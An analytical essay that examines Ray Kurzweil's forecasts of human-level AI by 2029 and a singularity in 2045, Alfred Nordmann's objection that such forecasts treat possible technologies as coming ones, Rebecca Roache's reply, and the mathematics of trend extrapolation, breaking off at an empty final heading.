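# Kurzweil's singularity forecasts: the objection that they rest on unbuilt technology, and what their track record shows

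## What Kurzweil forecast and which technologies the forecasts assume

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines become far more intelligent than people and technology changes too fast for anyone to follow unaided. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who founded companies in optical character recognition, music synthesizers and speech recognition. Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045, by which time he thinks people will have merged with their machines. He also forecasts robots the size of blood cells, lifespans as long as people want, and minds copied into computers. None of these existed when he made the forecasts, and much of the argument about him is over how much that matters.

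### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where he began by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

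The word "singularity" became popular through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", very close links with computers that make people superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend heavily on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware up to 1993. If the singularity failed to arrive, he expected that hardware progress would level off in the early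 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines that never "woke up".

Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity more broadly in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to the acceleration of technology as a whole, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He expects growth rates to stay finite, but thinks the curve will look vertical to people without enhancements. He uses self-improving machines to explain how the acceleration can continue once it has outpaced human thinking.

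An objection to Good's argument may not apply to Kurzweil's, and vice versa. Good argued that if someone builds a machine of a certain kind, an intelligence explosion follows. This argument doesn't specify a year, and Good guessed at a date separately. Kurzweil extrapolates his dates from charted trends. If those trends flattened, his timetable would fail, but Good's argument would be unaffected. Someone who doubts that clever machines would keep designing cleverer ones could still accept Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Kurzweil also claims more certainty than Good's conditional argument can support. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he holds that the exponential trend proves the Singularity is inevitable.

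### Four books and their dates

Kurzweil has made his case in four main books. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990, though he dates it to 1989), he wrote that machines would inevitably come to greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the easiest to check because it gives separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He set the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also laid out much of his reasoning about nanorobots in a long 2001 essay.

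Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the last in a series. In *The Six Epochs* he expected supercomputers to have enough capacity to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with a machine and a person could not tell which was which. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him setting a harder standard, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass the Turing test without meeting this standard, so anyone who scores the forecast must first specify which version they are using.

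The hardware dates rest on a short piece of arithmetic. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 100 billion neurons, gave each 1,000 connections, and allowed 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's projected curve has $1,000 buying that much computing around 2023, though elsewhere in the same essay he predicts that personal computers will reach that level around 2020. He thinks large errors in the estimate hardly matter because the curve is so steep. By his calculation, if each neuron were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the delay would be about nine years.

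In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, model it region by region, and build its methods into machines. He relied on a trend here too, believing that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. But the mid-2020s date depends on both sharper scans and models of how each region works, and sharper scans alone do not provide those models.

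A nanorobot, or "nanobot" in Kurzweil's books, is a hypothetical programmable machine about the size of a cell or smaller that would work inside the body. Kurzweil expected the technology by around 2030. Billions of these robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan every connection from close up. They could also produce virtual reality by blocking signals from the eyes, ears and skin and sending artificial ones instead. Others would extend memory and thought by adding new connections to the brain. A person would swallow or inject them, without surgery, and could order them all to leave.

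Kurzweil's early lifespan forecasts were more precise than his later ones. In 1999 he forecast that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 and reach 120 by 2029. By 2005 he was writing that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. He expected biotechnology to address some ageing first, and nanorobots to reverse whatever remained.

Mind uploading, which Kurzweil called "downloading" in 2001, means recording all the relevant detail of a person's brain and recreating it, memories included, on a computer. In his 2001 essay he expected the necessary maps and machines by the third decade of the century. In his 2005 book he put uploading at about 2040. He forecast the Singularity for 2045, when "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*).

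### What existed when he made the forecasts

Unbuilt technology here means a device or method that a forecast needs and that did not work anywhere when the forecast was made. Some forecasts needed only for a working device to become faster or cheaper. Others depended on a component that a laboratory had demonstrated on a small scale, or on something that existed only as a design or an idea. The table sorts the forecasts by the least developed technology each one depends on.

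| Forecast, and year made | Date | What it needs | What existed at the time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with the capacity of a human brain (2005) | About 2020 | Much cheaper computing | Supercomputers at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the low end of his estimates for the brain | Existing device |
| Software models of human intelligence (2005) | Mid-2020s | Detailed scans and a model of every brain region | Models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred | Small-scale part |
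| Human-level AI, by the Turing test (2005) | End of the 2020s | The hardware and software above | Programs for single jobs, such as reading electrocardiograms or landing aircraft | Small-scale part |
| Nanorobots that scan the brain from inside (2001) | About 2030 | Robots that move through capillaries, sense neurons and communicate by radio | Scanners outside the skull; no robot of this kind | Design or idea |
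| Virtual reality from within the nervous system (2001) | About 2030 | Nanorobots beside the nerve connections of every sense | Transistors that exchanged signals with nearby neurons; no robot to carry them | Design or idea |
| Mind uploading (2001; later date from 2005) | 2020s, then about 2040 | A complete scan of one brain and a computer to run it | Slow scans of frozen tissue; electronic imitations of up to thousands of neurons | Small-scale part |
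| Lifespans as long as people want (2005) | No single year | Treatments that reverse ageing, then nanorobots | A gene change that kept mice from getting fat; no robot | Design or idea |
| The Singularity (2005) | 2045 | Machines that redesign themselves, and a way to merge them with the brain | Implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease; design software under human guidance | Design or idea |

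Kurzweil would dispute some of this sorting. He wrote in 2001 that scanning the brain with nanorobots "involves only capabilities that we can touch and feel today", and that the main remaining task was to make the technology smaller and cheaper. He could point to scientists at the Max Planck Institute who had built "neuron transistors" that could detect, trigger or suppress the firing of a nearby neuron, and had used them to control a living leech's movements from a computer. A group in San Diego had also connected artificial neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a purely biological one.

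These results support the claim that electronics can exchange signals with nerve cells. They are much weaker evidence for the nanorobot, which has to fit inside a capillary, reach the right place and stay in contact with billions of others. Nobody had made a machine that did this at any price. Making the robot that small is most of the invention, so calling the shortfall a matter of size understates it. Nanorobots therefore stay in the bottom category. Uploading is one step higher because Kurzweil also described a way to do it without them, by freezing a brain just before or after death, slicing it thinly and scanning the slices.

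A Nobel laureate on a panel with Kurzweil said that self-replicating machines built at the molecular scale were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed about a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he answered that the rate was doubling every decade, so that progress would take only 25 calendar years. (A steady ten-year doubling gives closer to 30; Kurzweil also assumed that the acceleration was itself speeding up.) The two men agreed on how much work remained, and their dates differed because they made different assumptions about the pace of progress.

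### Possibility, extrapolation and hit rates

Much of the dispute confuses two meanings of "possible". Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people can actually build it. A railway tunnel from Ireland to Canada is physically possible, but no engineering firm could build one. A train that runs forever without any source of energy is physically impossible. When Kurzweil writes that there are "no inherent barriers" to reverse engineering human intelligence, he is mainly claiming that it is physically possible. He has a good argument for this, since the brain shows that matter can think, but the brain's existence doesn't show how soon anyone could build another thing that thinks.

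Kurzweil bases the timing of his forecasts on extrapolation, which means predicting a future value by continuing a past pattern. Parents can do this with the marks that record a child's height on a door frame. If the child has grown six centimetres a year since the age of four, they can make a good forecast for the eleventh birthday. If they continue the pattern to the age of thirty, they will predict an adult more than two and a half metres tall. Both forecasts use the same method, and to see that the second is wrong, the parents need to know that people stop growing, which the marks don't show.

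A hit rate is the share of a forecaster's checked predictions that turned out correct. To judge skill, we need to compare it with a baseline, which is what an informed person or a simple rule would have predicted at the same time. Someone in Cairo, where rain is rare, could predict every evening that the next day will be dry and have a very high hit rate without any skill. A 1999 prediction that computers would get cheaper is similarly easy, so if it came true it should earn less credit than a correct prediction that life expectancy would reach 120 by 2029.

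### Critics, defenders and assessors

Critics who reject the forecasts argue that Kurzweil sets dates for devices, such as nanorobots, that nobody knows how to make, and that charts about computer chips don't show how to make them. Defenders reply that the method doesn't depend on knowing which devices will be built. Computing kept getting cheaper through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so a person who trusted the curve could be right about the price without foreseeing the next device. Defenders therefore expect gaps like those in the table in any forecast that looks thirty years ahead.

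A smaller group wants to score Kurzweil's predictions before taking a side. He has been publishing predictions since 1990, many of them with dates, and this group wants to know how often he was right and how often a well-informed contemporary would have been right too. Their scores so far differ greatly.

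## The objection that a possible technology is treated as a coming one

Kurzweil's critics have to find a fault in the reasoning that an unbuilt device will one day exist. It isn't enough to point out that nobody has built a nanorobot, because nobody had built a telephone in 1850 either, and someone who forecast one for the 1870s would have been right. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann claimed to have found such a fault in *If and Then* (2007). He mainly criticised ethicists, both supporters and opponents of human enhancement, for debating it as if the technology had already arrived. Kurzweil appears in a footnote, as the inventor whose reputation lends credibility to charts of accelerating technology.

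### From "if" to "then"

The argument has four steps, the last of which Nordmann leaves partly unstated:

1. Unlimited lifespans, links between minds and machines, and new senses would all need breakthroughs that seemed, in 2007, theoretically possible at best.
2. People who discuss the ethics of these things start from a conditional: if this technology arrives, then that consequence will follow.
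3. They go on to treat the consequence as a problem for today, without having shown that the technology is likely to arrive.
4. A consequence deserves attention today only if present conditions give some reason to expect the technology behind it.

If all four are right, the urgency of these discussions depends on an assumption that nobody has defended. Nordmann uses the phrase "foreshortening the conditional" for the mistake of dropping the "if" partway through an argument, so that a merely possible future starts to look inevitable.

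Nordmann illustrates this foreshortening with immortality. Suppose someone says that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann accepts this statement, which is true however small the chance of conquering ageing, because it does not depend on that chance. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This version leaves out the probability of success and turns a factual doubt into a moral offence, so people seem obliged to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed.

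Nordmann quotes the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That is much milder than the accusation of murder, which Nordmann doesn't attribute to de Grey or anyone else. The example therefore explains the error better than it proves that people commit it. A 1999 brochure by the US National Science and Technology Council, which Nordmann also quotes, is better evidence. In it, the Council claims that nanobiology will let people live longer, infers that there will be more people, and asks how many the Earth can sustain. The reader ends up worrying about overpopulation before anyone has examined the claim about nanobiology.

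A 2006 *Guardian* article made a slightly different mistake. It predicted that in thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants, and it assured readers that this was anything but far-fetched. Nordmann complains that the newspaper had not consulted cognitive scientists or medical researchers. It cited the fierce debate about the scenario as evidence that the scenario was realistic.

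Nordmann's argument is harder to use against Kurzweil than against the brochure or the article, because Kurzweil offers charted trends as a reason to think the technology will come, rather than silently dropping the "if". A critic using the argument against him also has to argue that the trends are poor evidence for the particular device. That is easier to argue about software models of the brain than about the price of computing, which the charts measure directly.

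### Plumbing, the burden of proof and the laws of nature

Nordmann found several other arguments that make a remote technology look close. One treats radical enhancement as a continuation of what people have always done. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said of the attempt to transcend human nature, "That's what agriculture is. That's what plumbing is", and he also listed clothes and transport. Someone who accepts this has little reason to doubt the next step, because people have taken such steps for thousands of years.

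Nordmann calls this conflation and says Caplan is wrong. Plumbing makes the world easier to live in but leaves people's bodies and needs unchanged. A railway carries people quickly without making them any faster themselves. These inventions change how people live, but they bring new dependencies along with new powers, so Nordmann sees no steady movement away from human limits. He adds that plumbing and railways are public works, whereas the enhancement Caplan was defending would upgrade individuals one at a time.

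The two sorts of technology are less distinct than Nordmann's argument requires. Vaccines and pacemakers work inside the body, and he concedes in a footnote that readers will produce counterexamples. His narrower point still holds. The success of plumbing is evidence that people can build pipes, but almost no evidence about whether they can build a machine that travels through capillaries and monitors neurons.

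Nordmann also accuses the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of reversing the burden of proof. They had proposed asking people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would favour lowering it. Someone who rejects both changes seems to believe that the present level is the best one, and Bostrom and Ord suspected that such people were merely biased towards the status quo. Nordmann objects that a person who warns about climate change has to produce evidence, while here the sceptics must prove that they are free of bias before anyone has shown that the technology is coming.

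This criticism is partly mistaken. Bostrom and Ord asked whether greater intelligence would be good, and their test applies even to someone who thinks nobody will ever invent a way to provide it. Nordmann has a better case against a separate essay in which Bostrom discussed timing. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we can't be certain" to "both outcomes are equally likely". He compares it to the creationist argument that creationism and evolution deserve equal standing because evolutionary biologists lack absolute proof.

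Uncertainty about a date doesn't make all dates equally likely. But the words Nordmann quotes are a request to consider a possibility, which is more modest than a request to bet on it. A confident denial also needs evidence, and Nordmann calls the prospect incredible without estimating how likely it is.

The last mistake is to infer that something is technically possible because it is physically possible. Nordmann thinks many promises about nanotechnology rest on the unexamined idea that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow. He borrows a parallel from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who complained that philosophers of mind reason about imaginary computers without asking how much computation they would need. A program that passes for a person in conversation may exist as a mathematical object, as a very large number does, and still need more time or memory than any machine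 we could build would have. Kurzweil's remark about "no inherent barriers" makes it easy to make the same mistake.

### Why global warming is different

Nordmann accepts at least one very large forecast, so his objection is not to forecasting in general. His example is the statement that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. This has the same grammar as the claims he rejects, and it also describes an alarming future. The difference is that people checked whether the trend was real and likely to continue, then looked for ways to slow or stop it, rather than going straight to an ethics for life under water.

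The climate forecast also assumed no new human capabilities and no dramatic breakthroughs in basic science. Scientists use physical models to calculate the warming from conditions that people have already created. By this standard, Kurzweil's forecast of cheaper computing does fairly well, while his forecasts of nanorobots and the reversal of ageing do badly.

Applied strictly, though, the standard would have ruled out every correct forecast of a new invention. Inventions, unlike the greenhouse effect, depend on someone having a good idea, so a technology forecaster can never meet the conditions that a climate scientist meets. Nordmann also tests whether an extrapolation is reasonable by asking if it supports research that somebody is currently funding. This is a sensible way to decide what deserves public debate, but it is weak evidence of which technologies will work.

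A 1999 forecast by the geneticist Francis Collins is a good example of treating a possible technology as a coming one. As King, Whitaker and Jones recount in *Speculative Ethics*, he described a hypothetical 23-year-old in 2010 who takes a battery of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results. Collins knew the field as well as anyone, the Human Genome Project was well funded and on its way to success, and the forecast looked only eleven years ahead, but by 2010 medicine had not reached the level he described. Researchers could link genetic markers to disease in large populations, but the markers predicted little about any one patient.

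### Credibility, attention and intelligibility

Nordmann draws three conclusions, and they need separate treatment because each could be true without the others.

The first conclusion is that a forecast gives no reason to believe a technology is coming if it merely treats a possible technology as a coming one, so nobody should take it seriously as foresight. This conclusion matters most for Kurzweil's dates. It shows only that this kind of argument fails to support the dates, which could still be right.

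Nordmann thinks people have a limited supply of ethical concern and waste it on incredible futures while real technologies change lives unexamined. His best example is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can relieve tremors and severe depression. The same electrodes can alter a patient's mood when switched on or off. In 2007 this was already happening to people, while ethicists worried about machines that could read thoughts. On this argument, a badly supported forecast does harm only by taking attention from other issues, and even a well-supported one might do the same harm if something more urgent was going on.

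Nordmann's claim about intelligibility is that people cannot really imagine being other than they are, and so cannot say what an improved humanity would be. He sees no standpoint from which to judge whether the world would be better if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of such people would start fighting each other. He thinks enthusiasts get around this difficulty by treating a person as a machine with adjustable parts and describing improvement in comparatives such as "smarter" and "stronger".

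This may be a fair criticism of some talk about perfecting humanity, but it hardly weakens a forecast that gives a date. People can check whether a robot reaches the right capillary by 2030 without knowing whether they would be better off for it. Nordmann himself notes that some people might welcome the Singularity because they can't imagine what it would be like. He also has no objection to immortality as a thought experiment. Philosophers have long reasoned about deceiving demons without believing in them, and he thinks stories about enhanced people can likewise help us understand what we want.

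### When a forecast needs several inventions

Foreshortening is dangerous enough with one "if", and most of Kurzweil's forecasts contain several. Suppose a forecast needs five technologies by a certain date, and suppose each has a 70% chance of arriving in time, given that the earlier ones have arrived. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Each step looks like a good bet. The chance of all five is

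0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Someone who finds every step plausible can easily come away believing the whole forecast, when by their own estimates it will probably fail.

Defenders can answer that engineers usually have more than one way to do something. If one of the steps has a second method, also with a 70% chance of working and independent of the first, the step's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, because it fails only if both methods fail. How much this helps the whole forecast depends on which steps have alternatives.

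| Ways of reaching the goal | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One route with five steps | 0.7⁵ | About 17% |
| The same route, with a second method for one step | 0.91 × 0.7⁴ | About 22% |
| Two entirely separate routes with five steps each | 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)² | About 31% |
| One route, with a second method for every step | 0.91⁵ | About 62% |

The defenders' answer is serious, because alternatives at every step turn a forecast that will probably fail into one that will probably succeed. But it works only if the alternatives are independent of each other. If computer hardware had stalled, three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence would have failed together. Kurzweil has a second method for scanning a brain, which uses frozen slices instead of nanorobots, but both methods need a computer that can run the result and enough understanding to know which details matter.

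Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, has the same structure. King and colleagues divide it into preparation and freezing, storage, repair and resuscitation, and the life that follows. Freezing is already a problem, because nobody can cool a whole human body to a glass-like state throughout. Some companies offer to store only the head, which is smaller and so easier to cool evenly. This might improve the odds of a good freeze, but not of resuscitation.

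The multiplication is also easy to abuse. A 90% chance at each of the five steps gives 59%, and a 50% chance gives 3%, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. A critic can make it as low as they like by splitting the work into more steps and leaving each at 70%. Another mistake is to judge each technology alone, when success with one may help with the next. Someone who expects human-level AI to do much of the later engineering will reasonably give nanorobots better odds once the AI exists. The calculation requires the forecaster to name the steps and defend a number for each, though it can't settle whether the forecast is right.

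### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, concentrating on his claim that speculation wastes ethical concern. She argued that whether an outcome deserves attention depends on the size of the stakes as well as its likelihood. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be terrible enough.

Roache used this point against two other writers on nanotechnology, John Weckert and James Moor, who wanted policymakers to take precautions only against "credible" threats. People usually adopt a precautionary principle to be more careful than a cost-benefit analysis would make them. She noted that Weckert and Moor's version would sometimes be less careful, since it would ignore unlikely disasters that a cost-benefit analysis would count.

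Her other main argument was that if ethicists had to avoid scenarios that seemed too speculative, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She concluded that speculation was a red herring and that ethicists should ask what matters most, which might be a current problem, a likely one or a remote one.

The history of genomics gives her some support. The Human Genome Project set aside 5% of its budget for the ethical, legal and social questions that genetic knowledge might raise, including its use by employers and insurers. The medical timetable was far too optimistic, but King and colleagues still judge the effort worthwhile because it helped people prepare guidelines and laws in advance. This suggests that preparation can be useful even when the forecast has the date wrong. However, the speculation was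 fairly cautious and concerned a technology that researchers were already using, so it is weaker evidence for preparing for nanorobots.

Roache's reply answers the claim about attention well, at least if that claim means ethicists should always put present or probable issues first. It doesn't answer the claim about credibility. She mentions Nordmann's complaint that speculation makes remote scenarios look more probable than they are, but sets it aside because she thinks it isn't a compelling case against speculation by itself. She also sets aside the claim about intelligibility, saying the problem arguably doesn't exist, but she doesn't argue the point.

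Roache cannot easily set aside the complaint about inflated probabilities, because her reply depends on knowing the probabilities. Suppose, in another invented example, that a remote technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and a present one has a 50% chance of killing a hundred. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 for the remote technology and 50 for the present one, so Roache's reasoning favours working on the remote one. But if enthusiasts have exaggerated the odds and the real chance is 1 in a million, the expected number for the remote technology falls to 1, and the present technology should come first. Judging whether high stakes outweigh a low probability requires a rough idea of how low it is, and Nordmann argues that foreshortening destroys this information.

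### The dispute after 2008

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studied science and technology policy at the University of Twente, cited Roache among those who want ethicists to reflect as early as possible on profound changes. They conceded that speculation is part of ethics. But the editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared, and Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what people could have done with the time spent on irrelevant concerns.

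Nordmann and Rip noted that few nanoethicists had looked at remote patient monitoring, which nanotechnology was making possible and which would change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. Many were discussing the dilemmas that would follow from enormously powerful medical diagnosis. Nordmann and Rip pointed out that more data wouldn't improve diagnosis unless somebody could connect the data causally to disease. They asked for "reality checks" on such promises, and observed that almost nobody had an incentive to provide them or to hold people to account for their claims.

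The examples make it plausible that speculation diverts attention from other questions, but Nordmann and Rip did not measure this effect. The "grey goo" example has the same limitation. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described self-replicating machines that might convert the whole world into copies of themselves, and the idea dominated public discussion of nanotechnology for years. Drexler later said that manufacturing at that scale didn't need self-replicating machines and that the old fears were hindering research. King and colleagues think the scenario probably took attention from more substantial questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. They may well be right, but nobody knows how many of the people who worried about grey goo would otherwise have studied toxicity.

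Limiting what speculation may be used for could reduce the disagreement. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School proposed that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory rather than make practical recommendations. Nordmann could accept that, since it leaves room for his thought experiments, but Roache could accept less of it because a severe enough risk might call for action while its details are still vague.

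In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) distinguished four ways people use a picture of the future. They may predict that it will happen, plan towards it as a goal, explore it alongside alternatives, or examine who promotes it and what they assume. He shares much of Nordmann's worry about foreshortening, and adds that even a well-founded prediction can make people forget that their choices still affect the outcome. But he thinks Nordmann went too far in a later paper, which concluded that responsible innovation does not need anticipation. Nordmann had defined anticipation as preparing on the basis of knowledge about the future, which covers little besides prediction. When people explore several scenarios to notice risks they would have missed, the exercise can succeed even if none of the scenarios comes true.

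This is a good defence of scenario planning, but it doesn't help Kurzweil. He predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029, and he can't claim afterwards that the date was only meant to stimulate discussion.

Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defended speculation without citing either Nordmann or Roache. They argued that writers can use an imaginary technology to expose a present injustice, as some have used the artificial womb to show how unequally health services already treat pregnant women of different races. They also thought some questions about distant technologies were worth studying for their own sake. But they said writers should state that they are speculating, explain what is currently impossible, and avoid suggesting that a technology is bound to arrive. They criticised an argument that opposition to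 genetic intervention is absurd because such intervention is inevitable, and found that opponents of genetic enhancement made similar assumptions about where it would lead.

These conditions are close to Nordmann's conclusion about credibility, although the people who propose them want more speculation than he does. Kurzweil meets some of the conditions, since he usually explains what engineers have and haven't managed to build. He doesn't meet the one about inevitability, because he wrote in 1990 that machines would inevitably exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.

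According to *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, critics now object that AI ethicists study hypothetical disasters at the expense of current harms, as critics of nanoethics objected two decades earlier. The essay also describes the objection that ethicists, by thinking only about the worst outcomes, offer no guidance for the much more likely futures in which AI changes society irreversibly without destroying it. Unlike Nordmann, who wanted ethicists to spend less time on imagined futures, critics who make this second objection want them to imagine more of the probable ones.

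## The case for extrapolating trends, and where critics say it breaks

Nordmann asked for a reason to expect the technology that a forecast depends on. Kurzweil's reason is the history of computing, in which costs kept falling as the underlying hardware changed several times.

### One curve through five kinds of machine

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He began with the mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census, followed by relay machines, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor machines used in the first space launches, and personal computers built on integrated circuits.

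Moore's law covers only the last of these five. Gordon Moore of Intel noted in the 1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that this would end by 2019 at the latest, because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, and named optical, DNA and quantum computing as other candidates. Objecting that Moore's law must end therefore doesn't answer his argument, because he predicted that himself.

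Overall progress in computing can be easier to predict than the individual technologies that produce it, because many research groups are looking for cheaper computing at the same time, and buyers will pay for it however engineers achieve it. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones.

Still, four changes of device make a short record. If we knew only that all four had succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, would give the next one a chance of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. The chance that the next three all succeed would be about 63%. Those are good odds, but far from the certainty of a law, and they are probably too high, because people draw charts like this one for technologies that kept improving.

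### From knowledge to exponential growth

Kurzweil also offers a mechanism. The 2001 essay sketches it, and the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), sets it out as differential equations. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W (computing power is proportional to knowledge)

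dW/dt = c₂V (knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power)

Putting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is compound interest. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, and computing power grows with it at a constant percentage rate.

That isn't fast enough for Kurzweil, whose data show the growth rate itself rising. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He therefore adds a third assumption, that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

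N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Now the percentage growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which is itself an exponential. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

a double exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. (The 2001 essay got the algebra wrong. The expression it calls a double exponential has t² in the exponent, which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one.)

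Kurzweil's conclusions follow from his assumptions, so the argument has to be about the assumptions. He calls the first, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, conservative because innovations multiply. A better circuit and a better processor design each speed up a machine that already has the other. But if returns diminish, so that doubling computing power takes four times the knowledge, the same model makes computing power rise in a straight line. If power instead grew with the square of knowledge, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth is the boundary between these cases. Kurzweil considers the explosive case and rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He doesn't consider diminishing returns, which seem at least as likely in a field where people find the easy improvements first. "World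 knowledge" also has no unit, so nobody can check this assumption separately from the curve it is supposed to explain.

The second assumption ignores the people who do the research. Faster computers help engineers design chips, as Kurzweil points out, but a team with computers twice as fast won't learn twice as much if it spends most of its time waiting for a factory to make test chips. The assumption becomes more plausible if AI takes over the research, though Kurzweil fitted his curve to a century in which people did nearly all of it.

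Spending is the easiest of the three to check and has the clearest limit. If computing takes 1% of the economy and that share grows by 10% a year, it reaches the whole economy in 48 years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy does. If spending stopped growing, the double exponential would become an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil also derives the double exponential by assuming that knowledge benefits from a network effect proportional to W log W, but he supports this by analogy with the value of the internet to its users.

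The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil's account is absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil had written that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that people would make the same amount of progress again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, so infinitely many such periods would be over by 2028. Kurzweil's own equations don't imply this, because they describe a double exponential, in which the doubling times shrink more and more slowly and their sum has no limit. The popular version of his claim is therefore stronger than his mathematics supports.

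### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The best-known objection comes from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that natural growth follows S-curves and that an apparent exponential is only the early part of one. Rabbits in a new country, for example, multiply until they run out of food. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic. If growth starts at 1 and the limit is 1,000, the logistic equals 1,000E/(999 + E) at the point where an unlimited exponential would have reached E.

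| Exponential | Logistic with a limit of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

By the time the exponential reaches 100, the quantity has doubled more than six times and the two curves still differ by only 9%. Measurements of computing power are rarely precise enough to show that difference, so either curve would fit the data up to that point, and nobody could tell a limit of 1,000 from a limit of a million. Sceptics have the same problem, because they can be sure that a limit exists and still have no idea when growth will reach it.

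Kurzweil agrees that each type of device follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new type takes over as the old one levels off, so technology as a whole continues to grow exponentially. He thinks the comparison with rabbits is a poor one, since technology builds on its own earlier products and on human ingenuity. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but says people won't approach it this century.

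*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) includes a theorem about multiplying several S-curves together, each starting later than the last, as when a second technology improves on what the first can do. The product grows exponentially at first. It keeps growing after the first component levels off, but the growth rate falls as each further component levels off, and growth stops after the last one does. So a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential, as Kurzweil says, but only while people keep adding new ones. The past curve shows that people did this, but not how many new S-curves remain.

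### The roadmap, the knee and the fit

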